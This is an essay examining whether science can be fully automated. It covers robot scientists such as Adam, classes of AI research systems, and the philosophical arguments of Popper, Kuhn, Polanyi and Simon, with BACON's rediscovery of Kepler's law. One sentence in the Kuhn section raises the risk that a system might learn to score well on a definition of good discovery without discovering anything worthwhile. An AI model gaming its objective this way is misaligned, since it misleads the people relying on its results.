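# Can Science Be Automated, and Will It Be?

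## What automating science means, and the separate questions it raises

Automating science means using machines to do work that scientists have until now done themselves. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) defines automation broadly, as technology performing tasks with minimal human intervention. By that definition, science has long been automated in ordinary ways, such as by weather stations that log temperatures overnight and by statistics packages. Attempts to automate scientific reasoning began in the 1960s, when a Stanford group built DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with first giving an AI program direct control of laboratory instruments, in 1990.

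Full automation means that machines carry out every step of research, including choosing the question and judging the result, without needing a human. Nobody has built such a system. People disagree about whether anyone could and whether anyone will, and they often confuse the two questions.

### Possible, feasible, done

Something is possible in principle if no contradiction or law of nature rules it out, whatever it would cost and whenever it might happen. It is feasible if people can build it with methods and resources that exist or are likely to exist soon. Arguments about possibility draw on logic, mathematics and physics, while those about feasibility draw on engineering and the record of working systems. Whether people will actually build it is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing who wants it, who would pay for it and who could stop it.

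People tend to skip the last step. Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel skipped it in 1998 when he said, "Whatever can be done, will be done." That same year Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human being, declared cloning inevitable because, he said, someone else would do it if he did not. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, puts the two remarks side by side and treats human cloning as one of the most instructive futures that *Wired* magazine once imagined.

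Cloning a mammal means moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, after some 250 failures. Greely's *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) describes how a team in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013 to make stem cells, and how a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys in 2018, with two live births from about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. Greely, a law professor at Stanford, knew of nobody who had tried to clone a baby with these methods, although many countries had never banned it. The United Nations passed a declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, but Center for Genetics and Society's *U.N. Divided* (2005) notes that it has no legal force.

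Greely says he doesn't know the answer, but he offers some partial explanations. A simpler way of making stem cells removed the main medical reason for cloning embryos. People who wanted to cause a sensation turned their attention to gene editing. The three-year prison sentence of He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos that became children, may have frightened others.

Human cloning is not a clean example, though, because its feasibility is disputed. The scientists behind Chile's first cloned horse told Castro (2026), in *The researchers who achieved Chile’s first cloned horse*, that cloning humans would not be complicated and that the only limitation is ethical. Their first clone, a cow, died at three months. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* reports live-birth rates of 1.5% to 2.5% for cloned macaques and 1% to 3% for most mammals, and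 Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, still describes the technique as inefficient and costly. The ethical objection is therefore partly technical, because the method usually fails and sometimes produces sick offspring, which makes it feasible only for someone willing to accept those failures.

Supersonic passenger flight is a better example because airlines sold tickets for it. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) traces much of the American history to 1964, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had aircraft make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to learn how much noise the public would tolerate. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA effectively banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Smithsonian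 magazine's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* argues that such an aircraft is within the state of the art and that politics and entrenched business interests got in the way, disputing the usual explanation for what followed, which is that the economics never worked.

Supersonic airliners could also still return. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land and limit noise instead of speed, with final rules due by mid-2027. In November the company Boom Supersonic fired a prototype engine core for the first time. Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, reports that the company intends the core for power generation as well as aircraft, so a second market may help pay for it. The head of United Airlines nevertheless expects Boom's airliner to miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture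 Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). A claim that something is not done holds only as of a particular date, because laws and markets can change even when the physics does not.

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists cases of this kind, including geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimates the value forgone by not running such trials during COVID-19 at a trillion dollars or more. Because the list was compiled by looking for restraint, it cannot show how common restraint is, but it is enough to refute Grove's "whatever".

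Musslick and colleagues similarly distinguish, within science, what makes a practice hard to automate from whether anyone has good reason to want it automated. The case for automation is strong in the search for new drugs, where the need is clear and the question is well defined. It is weaker in basic research if the purpose is for people to understand something. They suggest that fully automating the choice of research questions may be undesirable as well as impractical.

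### The research cycle, worked through on yeast

Research is a cycle of choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the result and revising. A small problem in biology shows what a machine would have to do at each step. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. Biologists have good reason to think that baker's yeast contains certain enzymes, but they don't know which genes carry the instructions for them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how a laboratory robot called Adam worked on such cases.

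The machine finds a question by searching a computer model of yeast chemistry for enzymes with no gene assigned to them, which is little more than a lookup. People had already made the harder choice when they decided that yeast was worth studying and that missing genes were a gap worth filling. Musslick and colleagues point out that such choices draw on colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements, which are hard to collect and harder to put into a form a machine can process.

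To form hypotheses, the machine takes the known sequences of genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms and searches the yeast genome for similar ones. Each match gives the hypothesis that this yeast gene makes the enzyme, and there are usually several matches. Logicians call this step abduction, which means inferring a fact that would explain what one already knows.

Nobody can see a gene "making an enzyme" in a growth experiment, so the design step has to derive something visible from the hypothesis. If the gene really does make the enzyme, then yeast without that gene should have trouble with the reaction, and feeding it a suitable related substance should change how it grows. The substance might help any yeast, however. The test therefore needs four groups: the strain without the gene and the normal strain, each with and without the added substance. Writing *G* for growth, the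 quantity of interest is

(*G* deleted, fed − *G* deleted, unfed) − (*G* normal, fed − *G* normal, unfed).

If the substance has the same effect on both strains, this is zero, and the result does not support the hypothesis. The machine must also repeat each condition and spread the repeats across the plate, so that an anomaly in one corner is not mistaken for the effect of a gene. It has to consider the budget too. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes the aim as identifying all the missing genes at the lowest total cost. This example has few possible experiments, but most of science has many more, and Musslick and colleagues warn that the number of candidate designs can grow exponentially with the number of design choices.

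Robot arms, liquid dispensers and incubators run the test. An optical instrument measures how cloudy each well becomes, a proxy for the amount of yeast in it. A typical experiment takes four days. Yeast is unusually well suited to automation because it is small, grows quickly and is easy to measure. Recording from inside a living brain or running a social experiment requires far more capable hardware, and Musslick and colleagues think such physical tasks may prove harder to automate than the thinking.

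Interpretation starts with statistics. The software smooths the growth curves, extracts figures such as the growth rate, and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The robot then has to infer from a change in growth that a particular gene makes a particular enzyme, and in one case it got this wrong. It had predicted that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase, and tests with 11 substances agreed. But the gene is also known to make part of a kinase, a protein that helps to regulate the cell's chemistry, which could account for the same growth pattern. The gene may do both jobs, and Sparkes and colleagues mention some evidence for that. The robot's hypotheses never included the kinase explanation because its model of yeast had no way to represent control by kinases.

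Revising the model normally means adding the new gene and starting the next round from there. In the kinase case, somebody had to add a new kind of thing to the model, because the software could only add entries of existing kinds. King generalises the point: "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." King's requirements for more autonomous systems include the ability to change their own representation of a problem.

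### Four classes of system

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise papers and write code. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and shifting it towards whatever scored well. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps, though usage of the term varies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no widely accepted definition, and the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that an agent works with little or no human oversight.

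King's survey, from August 2026, distinguishes four classes.

| Class | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assistant | Supports one or more research activities under close human direction | A tool for literature search or data analysis |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out research on a computer in many steps; need not touch the physical world | Co-Scientist, which generates, debates and ranks biomedical hypotheses |
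| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain | A-Lab, which synthesises inorganic materials |
| AI scientist | Joins hypothesis, test, interpretation and revision, with a stated degree of autonomy | Adam |

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, has probably been more useful to biologists than anything in the lower three rows. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. It still belongs with the assistants because people chose the problem, fixed the form of the inputs and outputs, selected the training data and decided what would count as success. AlphaFold does not plan a sequence of research steps, so it is not an agentic system. It runs no experiments, so it is not a self-driving laboratory, and it neither proposes explanations nor revises them in light of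 results, as an AI scientist must. It does one step of the research cycle extremely well. Musslick and colleagues discuss it under hypothesis generation, which is reasonable because biologists can test a predicted structure.

The boundary between agentic systems and AI scientists is less firm. The AI Scientist, a program from 2024, takes an idea in machine learning through code and analysis to a finished paper. King classes it as an agentic system despite its name, because it works only in software and its findings stay close to the code it starts from. But King's definition of an AI scientist allows experiments on a computer as well as physical ones, so a similar program that revised its hypotheses more seriously might qualify. The classes are still useful, but they are one participant's way of dividing the field, since King also helped build Adam, which the survey presents as the first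 system in the highest class.

King grades autonomy on a separate scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system does a single bounded task. A level 3 system chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, but people set the question. A level 5 system would identify important problems, invent its own concepts and methods, and need no human in the process of discovery, which comes close to full automation. The scale measures only how little people intervene, and King allows that a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produced trivial or mistaken work.

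### Parts and wholes, AI research and science

King holds that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integration. Even if that is right, automating each task separately does not automate the whole process, because errors also arise between tasks. A good experimental design can turn into the wrong instructions for an instrument, and a correct statistical analysis can answer the wrong question. Scientists catch many of these errors when they carry results from one tool to the next, even though nobody lists this checking as a task. Suppose each of the six steps in the cycle succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent and nobody checks for errors. A full cycle then succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and ten cycles in a row succeed less than 5% of the time. Real systems do include checks, so these figures are only an illustration,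 but a high score on each separate task is still weak evidence of how well a system will run unattended.

Musslick and colleagues observe that most of the work automated so far has had accessible inputs, manageable computation and hardware, and a clearly stated goal. The remaining tasks are therefore likely to be harder. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey published in December 2026, Guo, Di and colleagues describe systems that connect more and more stages of research, but they expect humans to remain central to framing problems and exercising critical judgement. Even with that much automation, science would not be fully automated.

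AI research also needs to be considered separately from science as a whole. Researchers can test an idea for training a better model by running a program, and the result is often a score on a benchmark. This makes two of the obstacles that Musslick and colleagues describe, difficult hardware and goals that nobody can state precisely, much smaller, although large experiments still require money and computing time. Mathematics has a similar advantage, since a proof needs no laboratory. Automating all of AI research would therefore provide little evidence that a system could run a yeast laboratory, let alone a clinical trial. King makes the same distinction, saying that completing a research workflow on a computer does not by itself automate empirical science.

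If AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the later systems might be good enough to take on biology and chemistry too. Whether they would speed those fields up depends on how much of the delay comes from the thinking. Suppose Adam needed ten rounds of experiments to find the yeast gene, and a better designer of experiments needed only two. Each round would still take about four days.

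## The view that discovery has no method a machine could follow

The robot Adam generated its hypotheses by comparing gene sequences, a procedure its builders could write down. Nobody has written down a procedure for arriving at natural selection or relativity, and a long tradition in philosophy holds that none exists. William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote in 1840 that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes how twentieth-century philosophers separated the "context of discovery", in which someone has an idea, from the "context of justification", in which people test and defend it. Many of these philosophers then left the study of discovery to psychologists.

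If this tradition rules out machines, full automation is impossible in principle, and better engineering will not help.

### Popper on having ideas and testing them

Karl Popper, best known for the view that scientific theories must be open to refutation, gave the tradition its most influential form. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) describes a scientist's work as putting forward theories and testing them. Logic governs the testing, in which the scientist deduces a prediction from the theory, and if the prediction fails, the theory is refuted. Popper considered how someone thinks of a theory to be a question for psychology, like how a composer thinks of a tune. He added his personal view that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas", though his main argument did not depend on it.

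*On the Idea That There is No Logic of Discovery*, a history of the doctrine, finds two standard reasons for it, both of which Popper held. One is that scientists cannot get from observed cases to a general law by induction, so they must imagine a law before they can test it. The other is the romantic belief that no method exists for imagining one.

In *Automating Science*, King, Schuler Costa and colleagues knew of no text in which Popper discussed whether discovery could be mechanised, but they thought it reasonable to infer that he would have denied it. The inference needs the further premise that a machine can have new ideas only by following a logical method of having them.

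Whether that premise helps depends on what "logical method" means. It could mean a procedure that takes in observations and returns a theory they justify. Popper may well be right that no such procedure exists, but a machine needs only a procedure that sometimes produces a good guess, and a way of testing guesses. "Logical method" could also mean any mechanical process that yields new ideas. A machine would need one of those, but the case against induction does not show that none exists. Human brains have new ideas without a method of the first kind, and Popper's argument leaves open that they do so by a physical process a machine could copy. Ruling that out would take a separate argument that brains do something no computation can do, such as those based on Gödel's theorem.

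Popper's follower David Miller keeps the two matters apart. *Machine Guessing* (Miller, 2018) describes science as blind variation followed by selection, like biological evolution, except that the selection is rational. Miller grants that learning machines may be impressive engineering but denies that we can learn anything about scientific method from them, because any rule they use to generate hypotheses is itself a guess. This thesis concerns justification, so it doesn't rule out guessing by machines. It even removes one reason to distrust them, since a Popperian judges a theory by how it survives tests, regardless of its origin. Herbert Simon went further and rejected Popper's view of how ideas arise. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, calls him an early advocate of rational discovery.

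Popper did discuss a learning machine, in a passage that King and colleagues seem to have missed. In "Science: Conjectures and Refutations", Popper (1962) imagines an "induction machine" that learns from repetition which colours follow which in a simplified world of coloured counters. He has "no doubt" that someone could build it, but he objects that its makers must do part of the work themselves, by deciding in advance what it will treat as similar and what kinds of law it can find. No event repeats exactly, so two events count as a repetition only from some point of view. He cites a report of puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and, days later, ran away sneezing from a rolled piece of white paper, because they took the paper and the cigarette to be the same kind of thing.

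That is a fair description of Adam, which could not consider the kinase explanation because its model had no way to represent one. But Popper says much the same about people. He thinks every animal is born with expectations, including that it will find regularities, and that these come before any observation and may be wrong. So people also start with a framework they did not choose. The important difference would be an ability to revise the framework when observations conflict with it, and Popper's argument does not imply that only animals can have that ability.

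### Kuhn on revolutions

Popper relied on logic to judge theories, but Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, thought logic was not enough. A paradigm, in Kuhn's broad sense, is what the members of a scientific community share, including their equations, their models and the solved problems they learn from. Most research solves puzzles within a paradigm. A revolution replaces the paradigm, and some of the standards for judging theories change with it. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn says that the choice between the old theory and the new one "cannot be resolved by proof", and that a scientist who resists the new theory for life does not violate scientific standards. If Kuhn is right, a machine with a fixed standard could not move to a new paradigm, because it would keep judging new theories by the old one.

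Kuhn thought that scientists share certain values: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, scope and fruitfulness. These values are vague and can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Copernicus's system explained more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but its calculations were no easier. An astronomer in 1560 who stayed with Ptolemy had made no error of logic. Kuhn's claim, as the philosopher Carl Hempel puts it, is that no generally binding principles compel a unique choice between theories on the basis of logic and experiment alone.

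The word "unique" weakens this claim, because there may be many acceptable rules for choosing, and a machine could follow any of them. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes one in which scientists grade each theory on each criterion and combine the grades by Majority Judgment, a voting method based on the median. Suppose a scientist grades theory A good on three criteria and poor on two, and theory B good on two and fair on three. A's median is good and B's is fair, so A wins. A colleague with a different idea of simplicity might grade A poor rather than good on that criterion and agree on everything else. A's median then drops to poor, and B wins. Both scientists have followed the same procedure correctly and still disagree, as Kuhn described.

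The philosopher Samir Okasha reached a more drastic result by applying Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to the choice between theories. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains his argument that if each criterion only ranks the theories, no function satisfying certain desirable conditions can combine those rankings into one overall ranking. Boyer-Kassem avoids this problem by using grades, which carry more information than ranks. But even if the problem were unavoidable, it would affect any chooser, whether a committee of professors or a program.

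But a rule for weighing the five values is still fixed, and Kuhn's deeper point is that the standards themselves change. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, suggest how a machine might change them. One would write the rules of doing science as policies, test different ones in simulated worlds, and keep those that lead to the best discoveries. Somebody has to define "best", and they recognise that a system might learn to score well on the definition without discovering anything worthwhile. A Kuhnian can add that the definition is another standard imposed from outside.

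That seems right, but scientists in a revolution don't have a higher rule to consult either. In Kuhn's account, they resolve it through argument and persuasion. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, quotes Kuhn as saying he never doubted that scientists can compare successive theories, even without a neutral language to state them in. If a machine could make such comparisons and change its mind in response to arguments, it would have the same basis for choosing between theories as Kuhn's scientists do. Whether anyone can build a machine that does this well is an open engineering question, which Kuhn's history doesn't settle.

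King and colleagues gave a more modest reply in 2018. They conceded that existing robot scientists could not do revolutionary science, but remarked that very few human scientists can either. This is a good answer to the claim that the robot scientist Adam was not doing science. It is less help in defending full automation, which would require machines to do revolutionary science too.

### Polanyi on skill that nobody can put into words

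Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that we know more than we can tell. People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. A cyclist stays upright without knowing the formula that relates steering to speed, and learning the formula would not help a beginner. Polanyi thought that scientific skill is largely like this. An experienced researcher can sense that a problem is promising or that an experiment has gone wrong, and students learn to do the same by working alongside people who already can. If nobody can state the rules behind this skill, it seems that a machine cannot be programmed to follow them.

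Kuhn gives a more detailed version of this from physics in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, where he asks how scientists connect their equations to nature. The law that force equals mass times acceleration takes one form for a falling body, another for a pendulum and another for a pair of coupled oscillators. Physicists can often agree on the right form for a problem none of them has seen before. When a philosopher asks what rules they used, they tend to struggle to answer, or they give rules that differ from person to person and may all be flawed. Students learn the skill by working through the end-of-chapter problems in textbooks.

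A philosopher could study past practice to work out the rules scientists follow, but more than one set will fit. Ohm's law says that the current through a wire equals the voltage divided by the resistance. One possible rule defines resistance as voltage divided by current. Another defines it as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument for measuring resistance. Suppose the two rules agree until someone applies a much higher voltage and finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes. Ohm's law has then broken down under the bridge rule, but it cannot break down under the ratio rule, so a researcher using that rule would conclude that the resistance had changed. Researchers would look for the cause in different places depending on which rule they followed.

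All this was a serious difficulty for programs like DENDRAL, which relied heavily on rules that chemists could state, but it is much less serious for systems that learn from examples. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, contains a very large number of adjustable values. During training, software compares the network's answer to an example with the correct answer, changes the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody supplies the rule, and usually nobody can find one by inspecting the finished network. Software now learns to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, in this way. The students Kuhn described, who work through one solved problem after another, resemble a network in training more than a program of written rules.

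So Polanyi had a good argument against one way of building a machine scientist. Part of it also applies to learning systems because, as in the Ohm's law case, two learners can fit every past example equally well and still predict different results for the next one. A network trained on what scientists have done may therefore extend their practice in ways they would not, for better or worse. It also needs examples in a form it can learn from, which is a problem for laboratory know-how that nobody records.

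### Cronin on setting one's own problems

The chemist Lee Cronin wrote on Twitter that AI "cannot in principle" do science, because it "is not autonomous" and "does not come up with its own problems to solve". *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, discusses these statements without claiming to know what Cronin meant.

If he meant that AI is bad at finding new problems, the blogger thinks that is probably fair for now, but it would not justify the words "in principle". He more likely meant that AI is a tool and that people supply its problems. In practice that is easy to change, because a short program can ask a language model what to do, do it, report the result and ask again. One might object that the AI still merely serves the purpose of whoever wrote the program. The blogger replies with three cases. In the first, someone tells a system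 to do "good physics" and it comes up with hypotheses that person had never thought of. In the second, a physicist fills a child's life with physics, and the child grows up to be a successful physicist. The third is scientists in general, who get their money from agencies that like their problems, and those agencies answer to politicians and voters. If getting a purpose from somebody else disqualifies the AI, it also disqualifies the child and the grant-holders, and anyone who insists on the test has to conclude that they themselves are the only autonomous scientist.

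Ada Lovelace made an earlier version of Cronin's claim when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing replied in 1950 that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow from what they had been taught. King and colleagues admit that Lovelace's objection has "real teeth" against Adam and its successor Eve, a robot that searches for drugs, because both are very far from seeking out their own problems. They also point out that the robots learn from experiments on the physical world, so the robots' conclusions do not follow from their programming alone.

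A defender of Cronin could say that the physicist's child was free to become a lawyer. Kureha (2023), in *Implications of Automating Science*, distinguishes automaticity, the ability to operate without someone else's control, from autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals freely. The child has both, while the program that keeps prompting a language model for its next step has only automaticity. Some theorists hold that autonomy requires life, but Kureha finds it unclear which feature of living things would matter, and not obvious that machines must lack it. Kureha saw little prospect of truly autonomous AI scientists in the near future, but that was a forecast about the machines people were likely to build, not a limit on machines in general.

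Science also doesn't need autonomy in this strong sense. Being free to give up physics doesn't make someone good at choosing problems in it. A system that never questioned the instruction to do good physics might still choose better problems than the people who gave the instruction. Research that people wanted done can still be fully automated, but machines must choose the questions.

### Understanding, judgement and the word "science"

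Some critics would accept that a machine could produce correct results but deny that the results were science. Krenn and Champion ask readers to imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction. Scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they would want to understand why the predictions were right.

Krenn and Champion take their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By this criterion, scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see, without working out any numbers, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. The criterion does not require a human, so in principle a machine could meet it.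 But it is hard to tell whether a computer has avoided exact calculation, so Krenn and Champion convert the criterion into a test of teaching, related to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. They admit that nobody can run such a test on a large scale.

Krenn has used AI to get results he could not explain. He and two physicists had it design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by events such as colliding stars. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors for twenty to thirty years. The AI found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. The physicists could calculate how the designs would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand the idea behind them. Someone who thinks science requires understanding can call this engineering, and that may be the better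 word, but the label does not change the designs' calculated sensitivity.

Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that science requires human judgement. Trees and bacteria assign no value to discoveries, so what counts as an important problem or a breakthrough depends on human needs and priorities. Tan, whose group has built a website where scientists rate research ideas from AI, concludes that "science without human judgment is not science at all". If that is part of the definition of science, machines cannot do science alone, just as a factory cannot make hand-knitted jumpers, though it can still make jumpers. Popper remarked that what to call a science, and whom to call a scientist, must always be a matter of "convention or decision".

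Tan also argues that nobody can hold a machine accountable for deciding which problems deserve money and attention. This argument doesn't depend on how a word is defined. It gives people a reason to keep such decisions for themselves, so it bears on whether anyone will automate them, but not on whether a machine could make them well.

King and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that a robot is not aware of doing science. They say that the same could be said of chess computers, and that they know of no philosopher who has argued that chess computers don't really play chess.

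Creativity is a harder case because the objection mixes a question about what the word means with a question about what machines can do. Kureha starts from the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. One way to do this is to combine familiar ideas, as Darwin did with Malthus's writing on overpopulation and the practice of animal breeders. Machines can easily produce combinations, but most are worthless, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought the rules for picking out the good ones were too subtle for a machine. Another way is to search an existing range of possibilities. The most radical way is to change the range itself, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's postulate about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries. A program could search for changes like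 that if someone gave it a list of assumptions to vary, but for most scientific problems nobody can write that list.

That last difficulty is about what machines can do, and renaming things will not remove it. But human researchers face it too, and Kureha concludes that there is "no sound ground" for saying that AI cannot, in principle, make creative discoveries. People don't know how to automate such discoveries, partly because they don't fully understand how humans make them.

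The question of whether to call a method creative comes up when it works but looks too mechanical to deserve praise. Charles Goodyear spent years mixing rubber with whatever substances he had to hand, until he tried sulphur and got a material that withstood heat and cold. Kureha agrees with the philosopher David Novitz that this was an important discovery but hardly a creative one, and has the same doubt about a proposal by Hiroaki Kitano of Sony to have AI generate and test as many hypotheses as possible. Perhaps neither method deserves to be called creative, but Goodyear's still produced the material he was looking for.

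## The view that science is a procedure machines can carry out

People who hold that machines can do science need to support the claim directly, because rebutting the arguments against it does not show that it is true. Some argue from physics that a machine could do whatever a scientist does, and others build machines to do parts of science and see whether they work.

### The argument from physics

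The general argument is that scientists are physical systems and a computer can simulate any physical system, so some machine can do what scientists do.

Anyone who believes in a non-physical mind will deny that scientists are only physical systems. René Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never respond sensibly to whatever people said to it, because that takes reason, which he attributed to an immaterial soul. Language models now do much of what he thought no machine could. A believer can reply that the soul does something else, but then has to explain what that is and why science needs it.

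The claim about simulation is also open to doubt. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. Nobody has proved the further hypothesis that such a machine could reproduce every physical process, although it fits known physics fairly well. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects it because he believes that human understanding depends on a process in the brain that no computer can reproduce. He bases this belief on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.

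A more ordinary worry is that brains are so sensitive to small disturbances that a simulation would soon diverge from the original. That matters for predicting a particular chemist's next idea, but a machine scientist only has to produce ideas that are as good. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic weather for next month without predicting it correctly.

Even a perfect simulation doesn't always do what the original does. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he denied that a simulated mind would understand anything. This matters less for most of science than it might seem, because a proof from a simulated mathematician is still a proof, and a computer can control the physical arms and instruments that an experiment needs. Searle's point matters mainly to those who think science requires a scientist who understands it.

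If the argument is sound, it shows only that a machine scientist is possible in principle. No foreseeable computer could simulate a brain atom by atom, and the argument doesn't provide a method that needs less computation. It also isn't specific to science, since it applies equally well to cooking. Alai argues in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* that a machine that made discoveries would prove that discovery has at least one logic, namely the program the machine follows. Building such a machine would therefore settle the philosophers' dispute over whether discovery has a logic.

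### Simon's answer to Popper

Herbert Simon, who won both a Nobel Prize in economics and the Turing Award in computing, spent decades trying to automate scientific discovery. Simon (1973) began *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* by remarking that it was unusual for Popper to deny, less than a tenth of the way into a book called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that such a logic exists.

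Simon thought people had been asking too much of a logic of discovery. In his view, discovering a law means finding a more compact description of data. For example, in the letters A B M C D M E F M G H M, trying every conceivable rule until one fits would take far too long. It is quicker to look for letters that recur. M fills every third place, and the other letters run from A to H in order. That rule describes the twelve letters correctly whether or not the next one is I. Simon separated finding the pattern from the problem of induction, which is whether the pattern will continue, so Popper's case against induction does not count against his view.

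"Look for letters that recur" is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing that it will succeed. Some heuristics shorten a search more than others, so there can be norms for searching well, and these norms are what Simon meant by a logic of discovery. *Abduction and economics* (Mabsout, 2015) quotes him describing the aim as advice on how "to proceed rationally and efficiently with a task of scientific discovery". Simon later gave human scientists some very practical advice in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* He tells them to pick a question whose answer somebody would care about and for which they have a "secret weapon", such as an instrument their rivals lack. He advises anyone who must work on a fashionable topic to put a cot in the office. He called science "a gambling game" and granted that none of this advice guarantees good science.

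Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) also answer the idea that scientific revolutions are beyond any procedure. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, they distinguish strong methods, which exploit detailed knowledge of a subject, from weak ones, such as trial and error, which work almost anywhere but slowly. Experts use strong methods on familiar problems, while novices have to use weak ones. Scientists in a revolution are like novices, because nobody yet has detailed knowledge of the new subject. Revolutionary science would therefore need only weak methods and a great deal of searching. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the searcher knows when to stop. They concede that Darwin had no more definite goal than to find some way of ordering a confusing mass of facts.

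### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon's group wrote a series of programs called BACON, after Francis Bacon, to show that heuristics could find real laws. The programs' best-known result is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit it, *P*. The program needs three rules. If a quantity has the same value in every case, the program records that as a law. If two quantities rise together, it calculates their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it calculates their product.

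The version described in 1981 worked on six planets, and three are enough to follow the steps.

| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* (Earth = 1) | 0.387 | 1.000 | 5.209 | |
| *P* (days) | 87.96 | 365.26 | 4,340.49 | *P* rises with *D*, so try *D*/*P* |
| *D*/*P* × 1,000 | 4.40 | 2.74 | 1.20 | Falls as *D* rises, so multiply it by *D* |
| *D*²/*P* × 1,000 | 1.70 | 2.74 | 6.25 | Rises as *D*/*P* falls, so multiply the two |
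| *D*³/*P*² × 1,000,000 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | Constant, so record a law |

Kepler's law is that the cube of a planet's distance from the sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. The program's rules are not specific to planets, and it found other laws by treating each result as new data. For example, it found that for a fixed amount of gas at a temperature of 300, pressure times volume was always 2,496. It found different constants at other temperatures, but dividing each constant by its temperature always gave 8.32. It then varied the amount of gas to complete the ideal gas law.

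BACON could also introduce a quantity that nobody had measured. Given only the names of some batteries and wires and the current for each battery-wire pair, it assigned every wire a number, its conductance, and arrived at a form of Ohm's law. Alai is unimpressed because the program had no theory of what conductance is or what causes it. He compares this account of conductance to saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

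The more common objection is that people had done the hard part before the program started. OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* notes that the data were in effect cleaned up, which made the task very different from Kepler's. The published figures support this. Worked out to more decimal places, they give 7.5000 for five of the six planets and 7.4956 for Earth, and Jupiter's period is about eight days too long. Someone seems to have calculated most of the figures from the law, whereas Kepler had to work out his distances from observations made on a moving Earth.

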